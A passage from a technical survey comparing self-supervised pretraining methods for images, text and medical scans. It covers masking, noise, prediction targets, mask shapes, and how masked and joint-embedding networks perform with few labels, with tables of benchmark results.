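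The last row is span masking, which hides runs of neighbouring tokens. When each token has a separate 15% chance of being hidden, gaps average only about 1.2 tokens. In a passage of 500 tokens with 75 hidden, that makes about 64 gaps, whereas spans of three make 25. T5 writes each gap's marker before its missing tokens, so spans shorten its output from about 139 tokens to 100. Raffel and colleagues concluded that the choice among these methods should depend mainly on how much computation they need. However, they pretrained on about 750 gigabytes of web text, so the differences between methods might be larger with little text.

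Clark, Luong and colleagues introduced replaced-token detection in 2020 with a model called ELECTRA. A small network fills the gaps in a sentence with plausible guesses, and the main network labels every token as original or replaced. If the small network turns "the pilot landed the plane" into "the pilot boarded the plane", the main network should label "boarded" as replaced. The main network therefore learns from every token, not just the hidden 15%, and never receives a marker in its input. T5's comparison did not include this scheme.

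### Masking and noise

One can also corrupt an image by adding random noise to every patch instead of hiding some patches completely. Image diffusion models learn this way, by predicting the clean version of images with varying amounts of Gaussian noise.

For text, the two kinds of corruption are mostly the same, because adding a small random number to a word has no clear meaning. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes masked diffusion as BERT's training procedure with a random masking rate. *BERT Is Already a Denoiser* (2026) notes that the masked diffusion training loss can be written as a mixture of ordinary masked-prediction losses.

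For images, they teach different things. *From Linearity to Non-Linearity* shows that adding Gaussian noise to the input of a linear autoencoder has the same effect as a penalty on its weights. With n images, noise of variance σ², and the encoder and decoder matrices A and B from the previous section, the average loss is

‖X − XAB‖² + nσ²‖AB‖².

The penalty favours small weights but does not specifically encourage the network to use distant pixels. In the earlier example of two pixels with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, adding noise of variance 1 gives weights of 0.40 on the pixel itself and 0.24 on its neighbour. The pixel's own noisy value keeps the larger weight at any noise level. When the pixel is hidden, the network has to rely on the neighbour alone, with a weight of 0.8. Measurements on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this, as a linear denoising network used a slightly wider area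 than a plain autoencoder, and a masked one used a much wider area than either.

Deep networks also learn different features from the two. In *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources*, Englert and Dubbelman (2026) pretrained a ViT-Base with each of several objectives, using frames from the same videos and 80,000 updates each time. They then froze each model and trained small task-specific networks on its features. The table includes I-JEPA, a masked method that predicts learned features instead of pixels.

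| Pretraining | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation (ADE20K) | Camera rotation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked pixels | 42.7 | 10.2 | 86.2 |
| Gaussian noise, clean pixels as target | 25.0 | 3.7 | 84.7 |
| Masked learned features (I-JEPA) | 48.3 | 14.3 | 39.0 |

The denoising network was far worse at recognising objects but nearly as good at estimating how the camera had turned between frames. The short training may partly explain its poor recognition, since diffusion models usually train for hundreds of thousands or millions of updates. Englert and Dubbelman also added each pixel objective to DINOv2. Masking raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 62.2% to 62.8%, while noise lowered it to 60.4%. When compute is limited, masking is the better choice.

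Other researchers combine noise and masking. *Low Light Image Enhancement Challenge at NTIRE 2026* (2026) describes a method that adds noise to a picture, blanks out some patches and trains the network to recover the original. The network learns to remove noise from the visible patches and to fill in the hidden ones. Qiu, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Improving Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture with Diffusion Noise*, add noise to a masked method that predicts features, treating the noise as a partial form of masking.

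### Pixels and codes as targets

He and colleagues also kept the random mask fixed and changed what the decoder had to predict.

| Target | Fine-tuned | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 84.9 | 73.5 |
| Pixels normalised within each patch | 85.4 | 73.9 |
| The 96 largest principal components of each patch | 84.6 | 72.3 |
| Visual words from DALL-E's image tokeniser | 85.3 | 71.6 |

Normalising the targets makes edges and textures count for more in the loss, and overall brightness count for nothing. Using principal components as targets has the opposite effect, because the largest components describe smooth variation and leave out fine detail. He and colleagues took these two results as evidence that fine detail is useful for learning.

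He and colleagues found that predicting visual words from DALL-E's tokeniser worked no better than predicting normalised pixels when they fine-tuned the network. They found no significant difference in detection or segmentation either. The tokeniser also depends on outside data, so normalised pixels are preferable for anyone trying to avoid such data.

### Learned features as targets

I-JEPA takes its targets from the same kind of running-average teacher as DINO. In principle, predicting features instead of pixels means the network does not have to model fine detail, such as individual blades of grass.

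The choice of which teacher features to predict strongly affects how useful the learned features are. Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, pretrained a ViT-Small for 300 passes through ImageNet with different targets. A linear probe reached 52.9% with pixels as the target, 56.7% with the teacher's last layer and 67.8% with four layers spread through the teacher. They suggest that the early layers, which stay close to the image, help anchor training. In longer runs that used only the last layer, the features began to deteriorate after 200 passes. This did not happen when the model predicted pixels or several layers. The advantage of predicting several layers was smaller with full fine-tuning.

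The best mask shape also depends on the target. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, trained a ViT-Small on ImageNet-100 with pixel and feature targets. For every mask in the table, the encoder received 76 of the 196 patches, and the network predicted 92 of the others. The scores are linear-probe accuracy.

| Mask shape | Pixel target | Feature target |
|---|---|---|
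| Random patches | 55.1 | 40.8 |
| Strips one patch high | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| Twelve small blocks | 59.2 | 49.1 |
| Four blocks | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| One block | 58.3 | 62.9 |

Changing the mask shape changed scores by up to 7 points when the model predicted pixels and up to 25 when it predicted features. Strips cover as much area as blocks and are just as connected, but they did as badly as random patches. Xie and Alanwar argue that the difference comes from depth, because smoothing inward from the edges can restore a region that is only one patch deep but not the middle of a large block.

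Feature targets are more sensitive than pixel targets to the choice of mask because the network partly makes its own targets. If it learns only to interpolate between nearby patches, the running average of its weights soon produces features that are easy to interpolate, and the loss stays low without the network learning about objects. This can't happen with pixel targets, which are fixed. To test this explanation, Xie and Alanwar used a target network with fixed weights, and the gap between random and block masks shrank from 19 points to 1.5.

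Random masks also worked poorly with feature targets in other studies. When Lowe and colleagues predicted four teacher layers, a random 75% mask gave a linear-probe accuracy of 32.3%, while their block masks gave 67.8%. *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) got its best results by keeping one block visible and predicting its surroundings, with a random shift so that the visible block was not always in the centre.

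When the model predicts pixels, the evidence on mask shape is mixed. He and colleagues found random masks best, but Xie and Alanwar's four blocks scored 1.3 points above a random 75% mask. Lowe and colleagues raised the linear-probe accuracy of a small masked autoencoder from 44.8% to 51.2% by switching to blocks, but they also changed how the decoder processed the hidden regions. The masking ratio probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since these blocks hid about 71% of each image on average, close to the 75% at which blocks did worst for He and colleagues. The network size and training length may matter more, since both studies that favored blocks used a much smaller network and trained it for 300 passes instead of 800.

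### Masks chosen by the network

None of these masks depend on what the picture shows. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a masked autoencoder learns early in training to group patches with similar textures and colours. Its method therefore starts with random masks, then uses the network to choose them after about 50 passes through the data.

1. It measures how similar the encoder's features are for every pair of patches.
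2. It splits the patches into two groups, so that patches resemble others in their own group more than those in the other.
3. It guesses which group contains the main object and ranks all patches by their similarity to that group's average.
4. It hides the highest-ranked patches, up to 75% of the image, but leaves a few random ones visible as hints.

Without the hints, linear-probe accuracy fell from 62.9% to 52.3%, below the 61.4% achieved with random masks, because the network had little evidence about the object it had to reconstruct.

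The gains over random masks were small. After 400 passes of pretraining, fine-tuned accuracy rose from 82.5% to 83.2% on ImageNet and from 81.8% to 82.8% on the bird photographs of CUB-200. Object detection improved by 0.3 points and segmentation by 0.2. An earlier method that builds masks from the network's own attention maps beat random masks on ImageNet but did worse on all the other tests.

Xie and Alanwar used a simpler method to choose masks. For each image, they drew 16 placements of four blocks and kept the one that hid the most large-scale structure, as judged from the mask alone. Compared with a single random placement, this improved accuracy by only 0.4 points on one type of graphics processor and 2.5 on another. Keeping the placement that hid the least structure lowered accuracy by 4 to 5 points, so avoiding poor masks seems to matter more than finding the best one. Learned masks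 are therefore rarely worth the added complexity. He and colleagues gained half a point with almost no effort by normalising the pixels.

### Video, sound and exceptions to the pattern

Across images and video, models seem to learn most from corruption when they can't copy the missing part from its immediate surroundings but can still narrow it down from the rest of the input. Xie and Alanwar found that hiding whole frames was the worst of their video masks at both 50% and 90% masking. It leaves nothing to copy within the frame, but the frames before and after are nearly the same, so the model can copy from those instead.

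The rule doesn't predict the best corruption for every kind of data. *Structured-Noise Masked Modeling for Video, Audio and Beyond* (2025) reports that irregular masks made from filtered random noise did better on video than grid masks, block masks, and masks that hide the same positions in every frame, and that they consistently beat random masks on video and audio. Text fits the rule only loosely, since T5's scores barely changed between corrupting single tokens and corrupting spans. Xie and Alanwar's account failed when they tested it on a third kind of data, besides images and video.

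## How masked pretraining compares with its rivals when labels are few

Someone with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled images will usually start from an existing pretrained network. The best one depends on the task as well as the number of labels. For recognising objects in photographs, joint-embedding networks are the safest choice when each class has only a few labels. Masked networks catch up as labels accumulate, and with a thousand labels they are already ahead on tasks that depend on where objects are or how many there are. For outlining organs and tumours in three-dimensional scans, convolutional networks still beat transformers.

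### ImageNet with few labels

The standard test is to pretrain a network on all 1.3 million ImageNet photographs without labels, then give it the labels of 1% of them (about 13 per class) or 10% (about 128 per class). Harder versions give it one to five labels per class. Lehner, Alkin and colleagues (*Contrastive Tuning*, 2023) and Alkin, Miklautz and colleagues (*MIM-Refiner*, 2024) ran these tests on many published networks.

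The table gives ImageNet accuracy. iBOT is a joint-embedding method that adds masked prediction to DINO. Data2vec 2.0 and I-JEPA are masked methods that predict a teacher's features.

| Network | Pretraining | 1 label per class | 5 labels per class | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | Masked autoencoder | 14.0 | 43.1 | 54.2 | 73.4 |
| ViT-Base | iBOT | 45.3 | 64.3 | 71.0 | 77.4 |
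| ViT-Large | Masked autoencoder | 14.3 | 56.9 | 67.7 | 79.3 |
| ViT-Large | Data2vec 2.0 | 24.1 | 72.1 | 75.1 | 81.5 |
| ViT-Large | iBOT | 48.5 | 66.5 | 73.3 | 79.0 |
| ViT-Huge | Masked autoencoder | 7.2 | 40.2 | 72.8 | 81.2 |
| ViT-Huge | Data2vec 2.0 | 21.6 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| ViT-Huge | I-JEPA | 35.1 | 59.9 | 73.3 | 79.5 |

With ViT-Large, iBOT led the masked autoencoder by 34 points at one label per class and by 6 points at 1% of labels. The two were level at 10%, and the masked autoencoder led by 85.7% to 84.8% after fine-tuning on every label. The comparison at one to five labels per class did not put masking at a disadvantage, because Alkin and colleagues fine-tuned the masked autoencoder and data2vec, which suits them better, and trained only a linear classifier on the frozen features of the other models.

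Predicting features instead of pixels removed most of the disadvantage. Data2vec's ViT-Large was slightly ahead of iBOT's with two labels per class and 5.6 points ahead with five. I-JEPA did less well. Its ViT-Huge beat the masked autoencoder by half a point with 1% of the labels but trailed it with 10%. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), which introduced I-JEPA, reports a larger lead at 1% (73.3% against 71.5%), and 77.3% for a version that takes images of 448 by 448 pixels.

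I-JEPA's successors do better with few labels. Qiu and colleagues added noise and gained 2.5 points over I-JEPA at 1% of labels and 3.1 at 10%, though with a ViT-Base pretrained for only 100 epochs. Lowe and colleagues, who predict several of the teacher's layers, got the best fine-tuned result at 1% of labels among the methods they compared, but their lead was smaller than with frozen features.

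The gap between iBOT and the masked autoencoder depends heavily on model size. At 1% of labels, iBOT led by 17 points with ViT-Base and by under 6 with ViT-Large. A small network pretrained on pixels is therefore the worst option when labels are few. Making it larger helps at 1% of labels, but not at one label per class, where the masked autoencoder's ViT-Huge scored half as high as its ViT-Large.

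The total number of labels may matter more than the number per class. On iNaturalist 2018, which has about 8,100 species, the masked ViT-Large matched iBOT at five labels per species (about 41,000 images) and led by 3.4 points at ten. On ImageNet, the two performed equally well somewhere between 12,800 and 128,000 labelled images. Both results are consistent with a crossover at some tens of thousands of labelled images, although two datasets are weak evidence.

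### Why masked features need so many labels

He and colleagues had suggested that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. To test this, Alkin and colleagues froze a trained masked autoencoder and trained a small decoder on each block's output to see how useful that output was for filling in pixels. They also used each block's features to classify photographs by the labels of their nearest neighbours.

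The encoder's early blocks improved both reconstruction and classification. The middle blocks greatly improved classification but barely changed reconstruction. In the last blocks, reconstruction improved quickly while classification got worse. The proposed explanation is that the decoder is deliberately small, so once it reaches its limit, training makes the end of the encoder do part of the reconstruction. Classification declined more steeply in larger encoders, which may be why ViT-Huge did so badly with one label per class.

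A classifier that uses the last block therefore starts from features tuned for a different task. Fine-tuning can fix this, but the last four blocks of a ViT-Large hold about 50 million weights, whereas a ten-class linear classifier on top of them has about 10,000. A million labels are easily enough to adjust those blocks, but a few hundred may not be.

The features also encode things that a classifier should ignore. Lehner and colleagues grouped photographs of 15 dog breeds by their features, without using labels. The masked autoencoder's groups matched the breeds only 18.7% of the time, and some separated dogs indoors from dogs outdoors. If a class's examples are scattered by background, one labelled example is a poor guide to where the rest lie.

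Alkin and colleagues tried to fix the decline by deleting or resetting the last few blocks, with little success. Deeper decoders need more compute, and a variant of the masked autoencoder designed to use one still showed the decline.

A short second stage of pretraining, also without labels, did work. Alkin and colleagues attached contrastive objectives to the last 8 blocks of a ViT-Large and trained for 20 to 30 more passes. Each objective matched a photograph with the most similar one seen recently. The masked ViT-Large rose from 14.3% to 57.8% at one label per class, and from 67.7% to 76.1% at 1% of labels, ahead of iBOT. So most of the information was already in the network, but in a form that was hard to use with a small labelled set.

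Lehner and colleagues got better results from masked pretraining followed by contrastive tuning than from training with both objectives from the start. A linear probe reached 80.2% with the two stages in sequence and 77.8% with joint training. The jointly trained network had learned to match views by their colours, a shortcut that later tuning only partly removed. Contrastive tuning also has limits on smaller networks, as it raised the masked ViT-Base to 63.3% with 1% of labels, still well short of iBOT's 71.0%.

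The other way to improve accuracy when labels are few is to pretrain on more data. DINOv2, which has about a billion weights and was pretrained on 142 million photographs, reached 79.1% accuracy with 1% of ImageNet's labels. A refined data2vec ViT-Huge pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs reached 78.1%, or 79.1% when Alkin and colleagues left out colour distortions during refinement.

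### A thousand labels per task

Testing on ImageNet uses the same kind of photographs that the network was pretrained on. The VTAB benchmark is a broader test, with 19 tasks and 1,000 labelled images for each. Seven tasks use natural photographs, four use specialised images, and eight "structured" tasks involve judging things like the number of objects or their distance. Alkin and colleagues fine-tuned several ViT-Large networks on every task. The table shows their average results for each group.

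| Pretraining | Natural | Specialised | Structured | All 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 74.2 | 83.3 | 68.5 | 73.7 |
| iBOT | 78.1 | 85.0 | 57.3 | 70.8 |
| Masked autoencoder, then contrastive refinement | 79.4 | 85.1 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

The masked autoencoder won overall, although 1,000 labels is far below the crossover on ImageNet. It lost badly on CIFAR-100, with only ten labels per class (50.3% against 68.3%), but won by 13 points at counting objects and 12 at reading house numbers. A likely reason is that matching the features of different crops trains a joint-embedding network to ignore the position and number of objects, which helps it identify objects but makes it worse at counting them. Filling in hidden patches requires the network to keep track of where things are.

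Refinement made the same trade on a smaller scale. It added five points on natural photographs and took away two on structured tasks.

Lowe and colleagues found the same pattern with linear probes on frozen features. The masked autoencoder's ViT-Large scored 60.1% on natural tasks and 45.4% on structured ones, iBOT's scored 68.8% and 40.0%, and DINOv2's scored 75.5% and 42.5%. DINOv2 did not beat the masked autoencoder on structured tasks even though it was pretrained on a hundred times as many photographs. Fine-tuning gave the masked autoencoder 68.5% on structured tasks, far above any frozen network in the comparison, so adjusting the features helps with tasks about position or number even when there are only 1,000 labels.

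Masked features need some adaptation, but training a small number of well-placed weights is often enough. *Revisiting the Power of Prompt for Visual Tuning* (2024) tests a method that freezes the network and trains only a few extra input tokens. In its experiments, this method beat full fine-tuning of a masked autoencoder on 19 of 24 tasks while training less than 0.4% as many weights.

Supervised pretraining can't be included in the ImageNet test, since it would use the labels that the test withholds, but it is a strong rival on VTAB. In *Adapters Strike Back* (2024), a ViT-Base pretrained on ImageNet-21k's labels averaged 76.5% on the same 19 tasks. It has less than a third of the weights of the masked ViT-Large, but it learned from ten times as many photographs, all labelled, and was adapted by training small added modules instead of the whole network.

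The amount of data probably explains most of that advantage. *Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compared published networks in more than 1,500 training runs on classification, detection and retrieval. A convolutional network and a Swin transformer, both pretrained with ImageNet-21k labels, were among the three best. When the pretraining sets were of similar size, networks pretrained without labels did better than those pretrained with them. Vision transformers also depended more on the amount of pretraining data than convolutional networks did. The study left out long training schedules and very large networks, the conditions in which masked pretraining gains most, and it did not test DINOv2.

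### Transformers and convolutional networks on medical scans

A pretrained transformer also has to beat a well-tuned convolutional network. Three-dimensional medical scans are a hard test because labelled datasets are small and nnU-Net, a strong convolutional system, configures itself for each new dataset.

*nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) retested 19 systems on six public datasets, training nearly all of them from scratch. The table gives Dice scores, which measure the overlap between predicted and true regions from 0 to 100. The last two columns give the score of the best system of each kind on each dataset.

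| Dataset | Scans | Original nnU-Net | Best convolutional network | Best transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTCV (abdominal organs) | 30 | 83.1 | 85.0 | 82.0 |
| LiTS (liver tumours) | 131 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 79.1 |
| ACDC (heart) | 200 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| AMOS (abdominal organs) | 360 | 88.6 | 89.7 | 88.0 |
| KiTS (kidney tumours) | 489 | 86.0 | 88.7 | 84.6 |
| BraTS (brain tumours) | 1,251 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.7 |

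The best transformer scored 0.3 to 4.1 points below the best convolutional network on all six datasets, and below the original 2018 nnU-Net on all but the heart scans. The strongest transformer overall, CoTr, contains convolutional layers. The gap did not shrink steadily with more scans, and was widest on the 489 kidney scans. The results on BTCV and BraTS deserve little weight, because scores on BTCV varied more between subsets of the data than between methods, and nearly every system scored about the same on BraTS.

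These sets also have more labels than scans, because an expert has marked every point in each scan. A network may learn more from 30 scans with outlined organs than from 30 photographs with one label each.

Isensee and colleagues develop nnU-Net and know best how to tune it, which could bias their comparison. To guard against this, they ran most of the transformers inside nnU-Net's framework and also tested a competing framework, Auto3DSeg. In Auto3DSeg too, a convolutional network beat the transformer on every dataset, although the transformer started from pretrained weights. But the framework mattered more here than the architecture, since that transformer scored only 52.8 on the kidney scans, compared with 81.3 for the same design in nnU-Net's framework. Its settings in Auto3DSeg were probably wrong.

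A more serious objection is that transformers are at a disadvantage when trained from scratch, and Isensee and colleagues say their conclusion applies only to training from scratch. They also criticise earlier papers for comparing pretrained transformers with convolutional networks trained from scratch. A fair test pretrains both, as Harsy and colleagues did. Their pretrained convolutional network was the best at outlining, 1.9 points ahead of nnU-Net, but masked pretraining helped only the ViT when the task was to classify whole scans.

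Pretraining thus improves outlining by about as much as the architecture gap in the table, but convolutional networks get that benefit too. A hospital that wants to outline tumours should start with nnU-Net and add pretraining if it can. A pretrained ViT makes more sense for a hospital that wants one diagnosis per scan.

### Small networks and diminishing returns

Many users can't run a ViT-Large. Bridge, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, studied a ViT with 4.8 million weights, about an eighteenth as many as a ViT-Base. They hid half of each image's patches and pretrained the network for 100 passes over 45,000, 100,000 or 200,000 ImageNet photographs, then trained it to separate pets from their backgrounds using between 250 and 6,000 labelled photographs.

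The table gives mean intersection over union, another measure of overlap between predicted and true regions. Between the two stages, the network in the last column also learned to classify landscape photographs.

| Labelled images | No pretraining | 45,000 images | 100,000 images | 200,000 images | 200,000 images, then classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 43.7 | 52.7 | 55.9 | 57.1 | 49.9 |
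| 500 | 47.4 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 54.2 |
| 1,000 | 53.3 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 62.4 | 57.3 |
| 2,000 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 61.8 |
| 4,000 | 63.0 | 64.4 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 65.0 |
| 6,000 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 68.0 | 68.8 | 67.5 |

Pretraining helped most when labels were fewest, adding 13 points with 250 labels and under 4 with 6,000. With pretraining, a model trained on 250 labels did as well as one trained on 2,000 without it.

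Adding pretraining images also helped less as the set grew. At 250 labels, the first 45,000 photographs added nine points, the next 55,000 added three, and the last 100,000 added one. Bridge and colleagues think a network this small runs out of capacity, which is plausible, but they didn't train a larger one to check. They also used the same number of passes for every set, so the larger sets got more training as well as more images. El-Nouby and colleagues had found that small collections need far more passes than usual, so the set of 45,000 might have done better with more passes.

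The classification stage lowered the score in every case, by up to 7.2 points, and the drop was largest where pretraining had helped most. Bridge and colleagues explain this by the fact that a ViT classifies the whole image from one class token, so training rewards patches for helping with that classification rather than for describing their own part of the image. A small network has little capacity to keep both kinds of information.

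Their conclusion that this stage can cancel the benefit of pretraining is too strong. In 17 of the 18 combinations they tested, the network with both stages still beat the one without pretraining. The stage was also harsh, running for 200 passes on about 14,000 pictures of scenes such as forests and buildings, at eight times the pretraining learning rate.

To test whether the unrelated pictures caused the damage, Bridge and colleagues replaced them with the pet photographs and measured how well a linear classifier could tell pet from background using single patches. Accuracy was 79.5% after masked pretraining, 76.1% after classifying scenes and 78.6% after classifying pets. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the mismatch in subject. Accuracy rose to 93.3% when the intermediate stage used targets for each patch instead of each picture, but this is unsurprising because that task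 is so close to the final one.

Larger networks can have the same problem. In *Adapters Strike Back*, extra classification training on ImageNet slightly improved a ViT-Base on VTAB's natural photographs but lowered its score by 3.7 points on the structured tasks. Someone who downloads a network to count or outline objects should therefore avoid one with extra classification training, even if it scores higher on ImageNet.

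### Choosing a pretrained network

For ordinary photographs with fewer than about ten labels per class, the best choice is a joint-embedding network with its weights frozen, or a masked one refined with contrastive training. The DINO family is the obvious starting point. Siméoni and colleagues released DINOv3 in a range of sizes, including smaller networks distilled from the largest, and designed it to work without fine-tuning. Frozen features don't remove every difficulty, though. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) applies DINOv3 to medical images and still augments its features to compensate for having few training examples.

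A masked autoencoder with full fine-tuning matches or beats its rivals when there are tens of thousands of labels and the network is at least as large as ViT-Large. It is also the better choice with only 1,000 labels if the task depends on the position or number of objects. For a ViT-Base or smaller, a masked method that predicts features is usually safer than one that predicts pixels.

The less the images resemble everyday photographs, the more it matters what the network was pretrained on. Retinal imaging, for example, has moved to its own pretraining data. *Color Fundus Photography Analysis* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) lists public sets for tracing blood vessels with only 28, 40 and 45 labelled images, alongside a collection of 904,170 unlabelled retinal photographs gathered for pretraining. A clinic with 40 labelled images can't pretrain much on those alone, but it can use a network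 already pretrained on the larger collection.
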